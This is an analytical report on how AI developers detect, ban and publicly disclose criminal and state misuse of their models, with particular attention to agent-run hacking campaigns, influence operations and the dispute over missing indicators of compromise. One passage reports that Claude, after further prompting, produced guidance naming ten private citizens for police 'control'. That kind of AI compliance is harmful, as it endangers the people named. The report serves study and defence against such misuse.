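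These two cases show that a security company with no access to the model's records can sometimes learn enough about an AI-assisted campaign to expose it, and that developers' reports do not cover everything that happened on their services. Two cases are too few to establish how often outsiders expose a campaign before the developer does.

### Before the misuse harmed anyone

By this test, developers failed in all five hacking campaigns in the table that used agents, because each attacker had stolen data before the ban. GTG-50014's affiliates had taken hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment-card records from one technology provider, and had reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. GTG-50029 had put people's political affiliations on a searchable website, and a ban does not remove any copies that others have made.

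Counting only published cases will underestimate how often developers act in time. When a developer bans someone who is still preparing an attack, there are no victims or stolen files, and there is little to report. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, and a campaign that ended on its first day is seldom notable.

A few published cases support this point. The North Korean hackers got nothing from Claude. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a surveillance platform for S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The platform was designed to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political loyalty. It was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had yet used its later stages against real people.

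A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write weapons guidance software and test-fired a rocket before Anthropic banned the group. The test seems to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Building a weapon takes a long time even when the software is written quickly, so Anthropic had some time to act.

However, unseen prevention is a convenient claim because it can explain any number of published failures. Developers could test it by counting how many of the accounts they ban for hacking had only researched targets, how many had tried to break in, and how many had taken data. They presumably already have these figures. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts counted techniques and scored risk, but it did not sort the accounts this way. Until somebody does, the claim is a good reason not to call the safeguards useless, but it is weak evidence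 that they usually work in time.

Influence operations were caught in time more often. Anthropic's September report covered nine, and Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The company said that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement and that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The Malaysian platform, for example, had about a thousand fake accounts, but its fake news site had existed only since May 2026 and its YouTube channel had posted a single video.

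A small audience does not always mean that a developer acted quickly. GTG-54002 published thousands of articles over many months and still attracted few readers. Propaganda often fails because it is dull or because readers don't trust an unknown website, and a developer that bans an operation after it has failed has not really caught it in time. Most of the nine cases lack the dates needed to tell whether the developer acted early or the campaign failed on its own.

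Other operations already had an audience. Russian state-media staff used Claude to help write material that went straight to established channels. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote, which was too late if the purpose was to affect the election. The matching posts that Anthropic found had modest reach, including one with about 2,000 views on Telegram.

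Audience size can also be the wrong measure of harm. An operation connected to an exiled Iranian opposition group rated only Category Two. Its operators had Claude imitate a real activist and talk to his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. These profiles could endanger the people in them even if the public never sees the operation's posts.

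In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but, after more prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In a related case, it helped a local security bureau over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked consistently. It did not report what happened to the ten people.

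It is unclear whether Anthropic stopped one operation before its testimony reached the United Nations. The operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote testimony for two people to give at the Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic writes that the testimony was "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it writes only that delivery was the goal and that it could not confirm whether any of the testimony reached its audience. If the summary is right, the ban came too late to prevent the operation's most ambitious deception.

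Chat misuse was therefore caught in time more often than agentic misuse, mainly because there was usually another step between the model's answer and any harm. Someone had to post a generated article, for example, and readers had to believe it, whereas an agent that copies a database has already done harm.

### Before the campaign had run its course

The developers have a stronger case here, and GTG-1002 is the best example. The group had been running several intrusions at once when Anthropic banned its accounts, so it would very likely have attempted more. Some targets may have escaped because they had good defences, and others because of the ban.

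GTG-50020 also failed to get what it most wanted, an unreleased Claude model, despite trying more than a dozen ways. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this failure was due to its bans and how much to the security of the companies involved.

Anthropic's response to GTG-50029 looks much less successful. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the campaign, but the hacktivist had already used stolen keys for a month, published the search engine and achieved most of what such a campaign could plausibly achieve. GTG-50014 used a single stolen key for three weeks, which was long enough to attack several organisations, including a non-profit it had already breached.

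Bogus Bylines is the clearest failure among the chat cases. Its Iranian operators placed articles for about 15 months. OpenAI has exposed Iranian operations since 2024, so it knew about the problem. But polishing an article is an ordinary request, and it is hard to tell that the journalists were invented without looking up their names.

An interrupted campaign may also resume. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, including for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned accounts in the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

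Some operations were set up to continue without further access to Claude. The man behind the fake news for rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and his software queued videos on YouTube well in advance. Unless YouTube removed them, the videos could have continued to appear after he lost access to Claude. A consultant in Mali had Claude design a national surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on the intelligence service's own computers and used a different model. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledged that the ban had no effect on the system.

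Banning an account does almost nothing to stop software that the model has already written. An agent is easier to interrupt during an intrusion, at least until the attacker finds another account or model. This is one of the few advantages that agentic misuse gives the AI developer.

The published cases suggest that developers often cut agent-run campaigns short, but rarely at an early stage. Only GTG-1002 has dates good enough to show this.

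### Before other attackers took up the method

Developers plainly missed this deadline, and they probably could not have met it. Anthropic found GTG-2002 in June 2025 and published its account on 27 August. The first GTG-1002 attack that Anthropic could confirm came around the beginning of September. The hackers had to build their framework first, so they had almost certainly started before they could have read about GTG-2002.

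The two groups therefore seem to have arrived at similar ideas separately. That isn't surprising, since anyone could pay to use Claude Code and it could already run commands. If Anthropic had published in June, it could have warned potential victims, but it probably would not have stopped a state group that was already developing its own tools.

In its November report, Anthropic predicted that the techniques would spread. The Mexican attacks began the next month and the FortiGate attacks the month after that. By Amazon's account, though, the FortiGate attacker relied more on AI to plan attacks and write tools than GTG-1002 did. By September 2026, every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated was using the techniques, some with free frameworks.

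Anthropic's own report probably did little to spread the method. It described the general design of GTG-1002's system and the order of the steps, but left out the prompts and the code. Attackers able to build such a system probably did not need the report, and a free framework would have helped others more. None of the later cases contains evidence that an attacker copied the idea from a developer's publication.

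The distillation case shows that a developer can get ahead of imitators when an attack relies on a specific weakness that can be fixed. The operators and the outside researchers both relied on a flaw in how companies protected a model's hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot had already used a similar method on Claude, so the fix came too late to prevent a second use. But after the companies responded to the researchers' report, the researchers could not repeat the same attacks on any of them, and presumably a latecomer couldn't either.

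Developers can't stop agent-run hacking by fixing a single weakness, because it depends on the ability to write code, run it and learn from the result, which is what customers pay for. A developer can ban each group it finds and make it harder to get help with the worst requests, but it can't take the method away from everyone else without withdrawing the product.

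## Did public disclosure give defenders what they needed?

Developers can't stop attackers from using agents to hack, so targeted organisations have to defend themselves. How much a developer's report helps them depends on what it contains. A narrative covers what happened, a description of methods explains how the attacker worked, and indicators of compromise are traces of the attack that others can search for.

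The head of security at a regional hospital might learn from a narrative that one criminal can now attack many hospitals at once. This may help her persuade the board to pay for better monitoring, but it doesn't show her staff what to look for. They can use a description of methods to write a rule that raises an alarm when, say, one account tries to log in to 50 machines within a minute. The rule may catch other attackers who work the same way, though it will also go off when the hospital's own administrators run a script that logs in to many machines. Her staff can search the hospital's existing records for indicators such as the attacker's internet addresses. If they find a match, they may learn the same day that they probably have an intruder.

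Indicators also go out of date fastest. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, had agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and each rebuild gives a file a new fingerprint. Attackers rent servers briefly, and the addresses then pass to other customers, so an old list of addresses can raise false alarms.

Old indicators are still useful for finding past break-ins if the victim has kept its records. Suppose the hospital keeps them for 90 days. If Anthropic had published indicators with its GTG-1002 report on 13 November 2025, the hospital could have searched back to mid-August, before the first attack Anthropic could confirm. The indicators Anthropic did publish on 10 September 2026 would have let it search back only to mid-June, too late to find GTG-50029's campaign in the spring.

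### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, gave a narrative and a general description of methods but no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, the British researcher who pointed out that the attackers' techniques were already detectable, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. A security consultant who goes by Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack.

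The most specific criticism came from djnn, a specialist in offensive security, who wrote that a threat-intelligence report exists mainly to help other people find the same attack on their own networks. Such a report would normally list the attackers' web domains, file fingerprints and tools, match their techniques to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and recommend what to do. Anthropic's report said the group mostly used open-source tools, but it did not name any. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to Digitpatrox.

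Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that the report left defenders unable to determine whether they too had been victims. He contrasted it with a recent publication on Chinese state espionage, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign counterparts included detailed indicators.

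Beaumont's "nothing" is slightly too strong. Anthropic described the order of Claude's steps, the kinds of internal systems where it tried stolen passwords, and the hidden account it created during one data theft. A good security team could use these details to check whether its alarms would catch a fast intruder who behaved the same way. But many human attackers do all of these things, so an organisation could not work out from the description whether it was one of the roughly 30 targets. Anthropic wrote that it had notified affected organisations "as appropriate", so it is unclear whether it contacted all the targets.

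The critics' two main complaints also conflict a little. If the attackers used only common tools, fingerprints of those tools would have been poor indicators, because they would also have matched legitimate security testers. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been much more useful. Anthropic evidently had some such information, since Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, cited overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese hackers.

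Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. This answers the charge that Anthropic kept the evidence to itself, and the private sharing probably helped more people than the critics acknowledged. A security company that receives an indicator privately can add it to its product, which then protects customers even if they don't know about GTG-1002. But organisations that don't use such a product get no benefit, and nobody outside these agreements can check how many companies received the indicators or how soon.

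Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, was more positive than Beaumont and credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but she shared some of the concerns about transparency. According to CyberScoop, she wrote that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

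The details Easterly asked for would have helped organisations prepare for the next group that used agents, whereas indicators would have helped them find GTG-1002 itself. Publishing those details would also have carried more risk than publishing indicators, because a prompt that got past Claude's safeguards might work for somebody else.

### Were there good reasons to hold back?

Klein did not explain to CyberScoop why Anthropic kept the indicators from the public. One possible reason is that publishing them would have shown GTG-1002 which of its servers investigators had identified. The group already knew that Anthropic had found it, because it had lost its accounts in September, but it may not have known about the servers. If the authorities were watching one of them, publishing its address could have ended the surveillance. That surveillance may still have been useful, because the group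 had apparently passed some of its access to other teams.

Attackers watch for signs that they have been detected. GTG-20006, for example, had its agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. But those products can also use indicators that their makers receive privately, so private sharing reduces the risk of tipping off an attacker but doesn't remove it.

A second possible reason is to protect victims. Some indicators, such as a web address that imitates an organisation's login page, reveal who was targeted. A developer can leave those out and publish the rest, which are the majority. In September 2026 Anthropic published attackers' addresses without naming the companies the attackers had broken into.

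These are good reasons to delay publication by a few weeks or months, or to leave out some indicators, but much weaker reasons never to publish any. Neither Anthropic's June 2026 study of banned accounts nor the hacking chapter of its September report added indicators for GTG-1002, although by September the company had known about the campaign for a year.

Critics' less charitable explanation was that the report was marketing. Daniel Card, who had called the announcement a stunt, also called it "marketing guff", according to Digitpatrox. The report does come close to a sales argument. Anthropic asked why a company should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. It then advised security teams to experiment with AI.

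A report can be true and useful even if its publisher has a commercial motive. Security firms have long used threat reports to attract customers, and many of those reports contain pages of indicators that anyone can use for free. The lack of indicators in Anthropic's report is therefore a better criticism than its marketing. Marketing probably affected what Anthropic emphasised, such as the campaign being the first of its kind.

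David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, has made the best case for going easy on developers that disclose misuse. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported his comments on Anthropic's September 2026 report. Agranovich expected some of the press to write that criminals had used Claude without mentioning that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he said.

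Agranovich's concern is reasonable, because a developer that publishes nothing avoids the headlines and may look safer than one that reports its failures. He works for Google, a competitor, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, though Google publishes similar reports and would also benefit from a kinder reception. In this case, Anthropic kept publishing despite the criticism, and its next collection of cases was longer and included the kind of evidence critics had asked for.

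### Corrections after publication

A note at the end of Anthropic's post on GTG-1002 corrects the stated speed of the attack. It gives the date, the original wording and the new wording.

Not everyone who had repeated the mistake corrected it. A summary by LexisNexis (2025), for example, gives the attack speed as thousands of requests per second. A security team that believed this figure might set its alarms for traffic hundreds of times faster than anything the group produced and miss an agent making a few requests per second.

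Other parts of the account of GTG-1002 changed without a note explaining the change. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that the confirmed victims included major technology companies and government agencies. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that the group had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries". The two descriptions may refer to the same victims, since some technology companies run critical infrastructure. But a power or telecoms company might have paid more attention to the first report if it had mentioned critical infrastructure.

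The June study also supplied some of the details djnn had found missing. It named the operating system the attackers used, a version of Linux made for security testing, and identified several of their ATT&CK techniques by number. These details came nearly seven months after the original report and seem no more sensitive than what Anthropic published in November.

In a smaller error, one passage of Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to "GTG-10002, as previously reported", apparently meaning GTG-1002. This could cause confusion because other organisations use these labels to track attackers. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, files Anthropic's reports by GTG number, so a wrong digit can stop readers from finding a group's record.

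### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for four of its five main hacking groups: GTG-20006, GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029. It also lists some for GTG-50021, which sold fake access to Claude. Depending on the case, the indicators include the addresses attackers operated from, web domains they controlled, and places where they stored stolen data. For GTG-54002, the network of fake newsrooms, Anthropic published a sample of the websites and said the full list was available separately.

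Security experts largely applauded the report, according to Martin. Martin thought it compared well with OpenAI's reports because it analysed several campaigns in depth and included indicators. It also partly met Easterly's request for prompts and code. An Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO noted that the report contained snippets of both.

The exception among the main groups is GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that used agents to look for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic published no indicators for this group and did not name the major security product in which the group had confirmed several flaws, so the product's customers could not know they were at risk. Withholding the name is sensible if the flaws have not been fixed, because other attackers would learn where to look from it. In that case, the most important step is to tell the manufacturer.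 Anthropic says in general terms that it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but in its account of this case it does not say whether the manufacturer was among them.

The indicators have two limits. First, the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted over nine months, and if an attacker used disposable servers, an address from the start of that period is now mainly useful for searching old records. Second, an address doesn't show whether a person or an agent was using it, so a list of addresses doesn't resolve Djnn's question about how a response team could identify an AI agent on its network. The hospital has to remove the intruder either way, but if it knew the intruder was an agent, it would know how little time it had.

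Easterly's question about reliability is also still open, because the hacking chapter of the 2026 report does not give the agents' error rate. Defenders could use that information. If agents often report passwords that don't work, for example, a burst of failed log-ins would be a good warning sign.

### How often developers publish

| Publisher | Public reports on misuse | Gaps between them |
|---|---|---|
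| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; June and September 2026 | Eleven weeks to nearly seven months |
| Google | November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | Ten to 17 weeks |
| OpenAI, collections | February, June and October 2025; February 2026 | About four months |
| OpenAI, posts on one or two operations | June, August, September and October 2026 | Eight days to about two months |

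Anthropic published case reports less regularly than the table suggests, because its June 2026 publication was a statistical study rather than a set of cases. In November 2025 it promised to keep releasing reports like the one on GTG-1002 regularly, but its next collection of hacking cases appeared 301 days later, in September 2026. In between, it published an account of distillation campaigns but no report describing any of the new agent-run intrusions.

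Google has kept closest to a schedule. Its Threat Intelligence Group has published an "AI Threat Tracker" about once a quarter since November 2025. A schedule lets security teams plan to read each edition and notice when one is missing, but it also delays the publication of finished cases. Given the gaps between editions so far, a case completed on a random day would be published about seven weeks later on average, even if writing it up took no time. Google can act sooner in private, as it did when it told a vendor about the flaw that criminals were planning to exploit.

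OpenAI's February 2026 collection marked two years of its reports. Since then the company has mostly written about one or two operations at a time, which should let it publish each case as soon as it is ready, but its account of the July 2026 distillation campaign still took about two months. Publishing cases separately evidently doesn't speed up disclosure much if the investigation and internal approval take that long.

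Collections do have advantages. By putting several cases side by side, Anthropic could show that unrelated groups had all turned to stolen API keys, which a reader of any one case might have thought was peculiar to that group. Collections also reach people who don't follow a developer's blog. Some of the results from the 832 banned accounts appeared in Verizon's annual report on data breaches, according to Guru and colleagues.

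None of these publishing schedules is fast enough for an attack that takes hours, and even a weekly report would usually come too late for the first victims. Publication can help only organisations that the attacker has not reached yet or that don't know they have been robbed.

For these defenders, a developer could first publish a short notice with addresses and basic precautions, about as quickly as Amazon reported the FortiGate attacks. The attribution and the full story can follow, because a hospital can block an address without knowing who is behind it. A quick notice will probably contain more mistakes, and blocking an innocent company's server does some harm. But taking longer doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Anthropic spent about seven weeks preparing a report that still contained the mistake about Claude's speed.

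### Private channels

Developers already share some information with each other faster than they publish it. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI.

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows why such exchanges matter. One group ran a network of fake dating apps, using Claude to talk with victims and other companies' models for the other jobs. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies. If it had only banned the accounts, the group could have replaced Claude and continued.

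These exchanges are more useful to AI developers than to victims. A hospital is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum and is unlikely to have an information-sharing agreement with Anthropic. None of the Chinese developers whose models appear in these cases was a member when the companies made their agreement, so members may no longer see any of an attacker's activity once the attacker switches to a Chinese model.

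Governments can reach more people. Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic continually shares technical indicators, attackers' methods and its findings with government and industry partners. An agency can combine what it receives from several companies and publish a warning under its own name, which would also spare developers some of the headlines that worry Agranovich. In the week of Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI jointly accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models, CyberScoop reported. The FBI's November warning about the ARTEX attack framework was another example.

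A public warning from an agency doesn't show what a particular developer reported or when, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes little is sharing a lot privately.

### Must a developer report misuse by its customers?

Three recent laws require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how signatories should do this. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

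| Text | Does it cover a break-in by a customer? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the harm is catastrophic | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| EU code of practice | Plausibly, if the harm is serious | Two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
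| RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New York State |

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three concern the model or the developer's control over it: theft of the model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The fourth, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, could most easily include misuse by a customer.

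To count as the fourth kind, a single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If the incident is a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002 took place before the law applied, but it almost certainly would not have qualified, because people approved the important steps and nobody has published evidence of losses on that scale. Probably none of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report would qualify either. The dispute over how much of an attack the AI carried out could therefore have legal consequences, but only if the attack caused that much harm.

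New York's final text follows California's closely. The main difference is that developers will have three days to report instead of 15. They will still have no general duty to report that a customer has broken into a company and stolen its data.

The European rules go furthest. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. Indirect harm counts, so the definition plausibly covers a customer who uses a model to shut down a hospital. Signatories to the code of practice have two days to make a first report of disrupted infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether such a breach includes a customer's theft of data from another company or mainly means an attack on the developer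 and its model.

If the five-day limit applied to a case like GTG-1002, the first report would be due halfway through the ten days Anthropic spent working out the extent of the campaign. The authorities would have preliminary information about eight weeks before the public got the full account.

None of the three texts requires a developer to publish indicators or give them to other potential victims. Data breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally require only the organisation that held the stolen data to notify others. That organisation can't do so if it doesn't know about the theft, and the AI developer may be the only one that knows.

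## What do the reports leave out?

Developers can report only the misuse they notice, and they publish only some of it. Anthropic, for example, picked its most notable cases for its September 2026 report. A published case is good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but it provides very little information about how common that misuse is.

The reports probably also make attackers as a group look more careless than they are, because careful people are less likely to get caught. Many of the attackers in the reports told a chatbot where they worked, uploaded memos addressed to their bosses or left their own servers exposed.

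### Why more reported cases may not mean more misuse

Suppose that a developer publishes 10 cases in one year and 20 in the next. In the first year, 200 groups used its model for hacking. The developer caught 20% of them, or 40 groups, and published a quarter of those cases. The table shows four ways it could have reached 20 cases in the second year. All the numbers are invented.

| What changed in the second year | Hacking groups | Share caught | Cases caught | Cases published |
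|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse doubled | 400 | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Detection improved | 200 | 40% | 80 | 20 |
| The developer began to cover fraud too | 200 | 20% | 40, plus 40 fraud cases | 20 |
| Misuse halved, but detection improved a lot | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |

Outsiders see only the last column, which is the same in every row. In the bottom row, published cases double even though misuse falls by half.

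The scope of the reports has widened. Anthropic's September 2026 report had sections on distillation and conventional weapons, neither of which was among the ten case studies in its August 2025 report. Google's February 2026 report described attempts to copy Gemini's abilities, including one that involved more than 100,000 prompts. OpenAI now covers only one or two cases per report, but that doesn't show that misuse of ChatGPT fell.

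Detection has also changed, and Guru and colleagues acknowledged that this may explain part of the rise in risk scores among the accounts they studied. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in an index of AI incidents and lists "platform detection investment bias" among the disclosures' weaknesses. A company that spends more on finding violations will find more, so an insurer that based its prices on the raw counts could charge the most to the developer with the best investigators.

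### What a measured rate would need

To calculate how often people misuse a model, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the developer reviewed, how many malicious ones it missed and how many innocent ones it banned. Someone independent would also have to check the figures.

Anthropic publishes the total number of accounts it bans. It reported banning 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

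These numbers are a real example of the problem in the invented table. The 2025 editions described bans for breaking Anthropic's Usage Policy, its rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026 the description also covered breaches of the company's terms of service and supported-regions rules. The wider definition may account for some of the increase between the two halves of 2025. It can't by itself explain the much larger jump in 2026, because the 1.45 million figure already used that definition.

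Anthropic doesn't explain that jump. It may have gained many more users, enforced its rules more strictly or faced more people who open accounts in bulk. One distillation network alone had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The figures therefore don't show that malicious use rose eightfold.

The totals also leave out how many accounts Anthropic reviewed and how many it banned for hacking, which was more than the 832 that Guru and colleagues studied. Anthropic banned over two million accounts in 2025 for all reasons, and nobody outside the company knows how many belonged to hackers.

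Appeals provide a little evidence about false bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. In the second half of 2024, the share was about 4%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have become more generous in granting appeals. Successful appeals equaled only about 0.4% of bans, but that is closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate, because most people who lose an account never appeal and some of them are presumably innocent.

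Cases the developer never detected are the hardest to count. A developer could have its own staff imitate attackers and see how many of the test accounts its systems catch. It could also compare its records with what others find. If security firms independently found 20 campaigns that used its model, and the developer had already caught 12 of them, that would suggest it catches about 60% of campaigns. The true figure would be lower if both tend to find the same careless attackers. The comparison also requires knowing when the developer first noticed each campaign, which published reports usually omit.

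An auditor could check a developer's attributions and victim counts without making anyone's conversations public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Its criticism concerned rules for managing dangerous abilities, but account records have the same problem.

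*Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) proposed a US review board with full-time members and the power to subpoena evidence. Its model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated how Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft in 2023. That board had no subpoena power, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. The proposed board could compel a developer to explain a case it would rather not publish, but it could examine only a few major incidents, so its work wouldn't show how common misuse is.

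Even simple totals can be useful, as those from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) show. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, had to help with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Many victims never contact the agency, so these figures don't measure all attacks, but they show what share of reported attacks was serious. A developer could likewise publish how many accounts it flagged for hacking, reviewed, banned and wrote about, without identifying anyone.

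### What outside researchers have found

Most outside researchers have used developers' reports as evidence without trying to test them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) drew on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and concluded that threat actors used models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. The developers had said much the same, and the paper's agreement adds little evidence for that conclusion because it relied on cases the developers had picked.

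The same paper mentions two more cases, both from other sources. It describes JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself. In the other, someone used a freely available framework that hacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. Both sound more autonomous than most of the cases the developers published, though two cases can't establish a trend.

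When other publications repeat developers' findings, the evidence can look more independent than it is. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, a standard reference for security teams, cited evidence of attackers using generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves", according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Someone who reads the same finding in Verizon's report and a developer's may think two organisations discovered it separately.

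In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), researchers started from the victims and tried to classify the level of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies over two periods. They found that breaches in the whole financial sector had risen from 927 to 1,300, but no source recorded how much AI had contributed to them. The researchers thought AI-enabled attacks had probably increased, but declined to give a classification because the public evidence was too weak.

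They also found that 87% of the reported incidents at large organisations were breaches in the first period, and 96% in the second. Attackers surely fail more often than these figures suggest. Organisations probably seldom report failed attacks, so victims' records also have a selection problem.

Press reports have gaps too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US securities regulator. The paper warns that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's owner, probably in part because journalists write about OpenAI so often.

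*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* is the most useful analysis for judging the reports. It rates six sources of evidence: capability tests, defensive uses of AI, free attack tools, criminal forums, investigations of break-ins, and developers' records. The ratings are one writer's judgment, but the reasoning is clear. Developers' records give the most detailed view of how attackers use AI, while investigators of break-ins can study an attack whichever model the attacker used. But those investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved, and many break-ins never get a thorough investigation.

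### Models and developers out of view

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. An attacker who does this sends nothing to the model's developer, so the developer has no requests to screen with a classifier and no account to ban. Egan and Nie point out that well-resourced attackers can also modify the model to remove its safeguards. At least seven Chinese developers now offer capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026).

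Egan and Nie wrote that Anthropic caught GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, only because the hackers used its platform. They also predicted that the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks would be harder to see. Anthropic clearly could not have seen the campaign if the hackers had not used its platform, though a victim might have discovered it. The prediction may be right, but nobody has the data to calculate what share of attacks are harder to see.

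Several attackers in Anthropic's September report stole API keys, so they evidently thought a commercial model was worth the risk. But attackers who had switched to a private model would not be in Anthropic's records.

According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, attackers are likely to leave commercial services if open-weight models offer similar value for money, if safeguards make commercial models too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model. The second condition makes it hard for developers to judge their safeguards. If a developer improves its safeguards and then catches fewer hackers, it may have stopped them or only sent them somewhere it can't see.

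When access is resold, the requests still reach the developer, but under the name of the reseller or of a customer whose key was stolen. If the developer bans the account, the reseller's customers can continue through another account, and the developer may never learn that they were separate groups.

Some developers don't publish reports at all. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about novel risks from their products. That category is broader than threat-intelligence reports, and the organisation campaigns for an American lead in AI. The lack of detailed reporting from the Chinese companies still matters, because Western developers have repeatedly found attackers using Chinese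 models.

A developer that publishes no reports may still ban attackers or inform its government. But attackers often use several companies' models, so when one company doesn't publish its findings, another company's account of the same attack can be incomplete.

Model cards, the documents that describe a model and its limits, don't fill the gap. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers listed in model cards with the harms recorded in an incident database. Malicious use made up more than 22% of the harms but only 4% of the risks. Press coverage probably inflates the 22% figure, but the difference is still large.

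Even the companies that publish the most do so largely by choice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described Anthropic's misuse reports as regular and comprehensive but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents.

### The British warning of November 2026

The NCSC's post "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", published on 24 November 2026, described attacks that used agent frameworks originally built for authorised security testing. The agents looked for weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some services went down, and some attackers gained a foothold for further work by agents or people.

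The NCSC thought that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Ollie Whitehouse (2026), the agency's chief technology officer, quotes its explanation that attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

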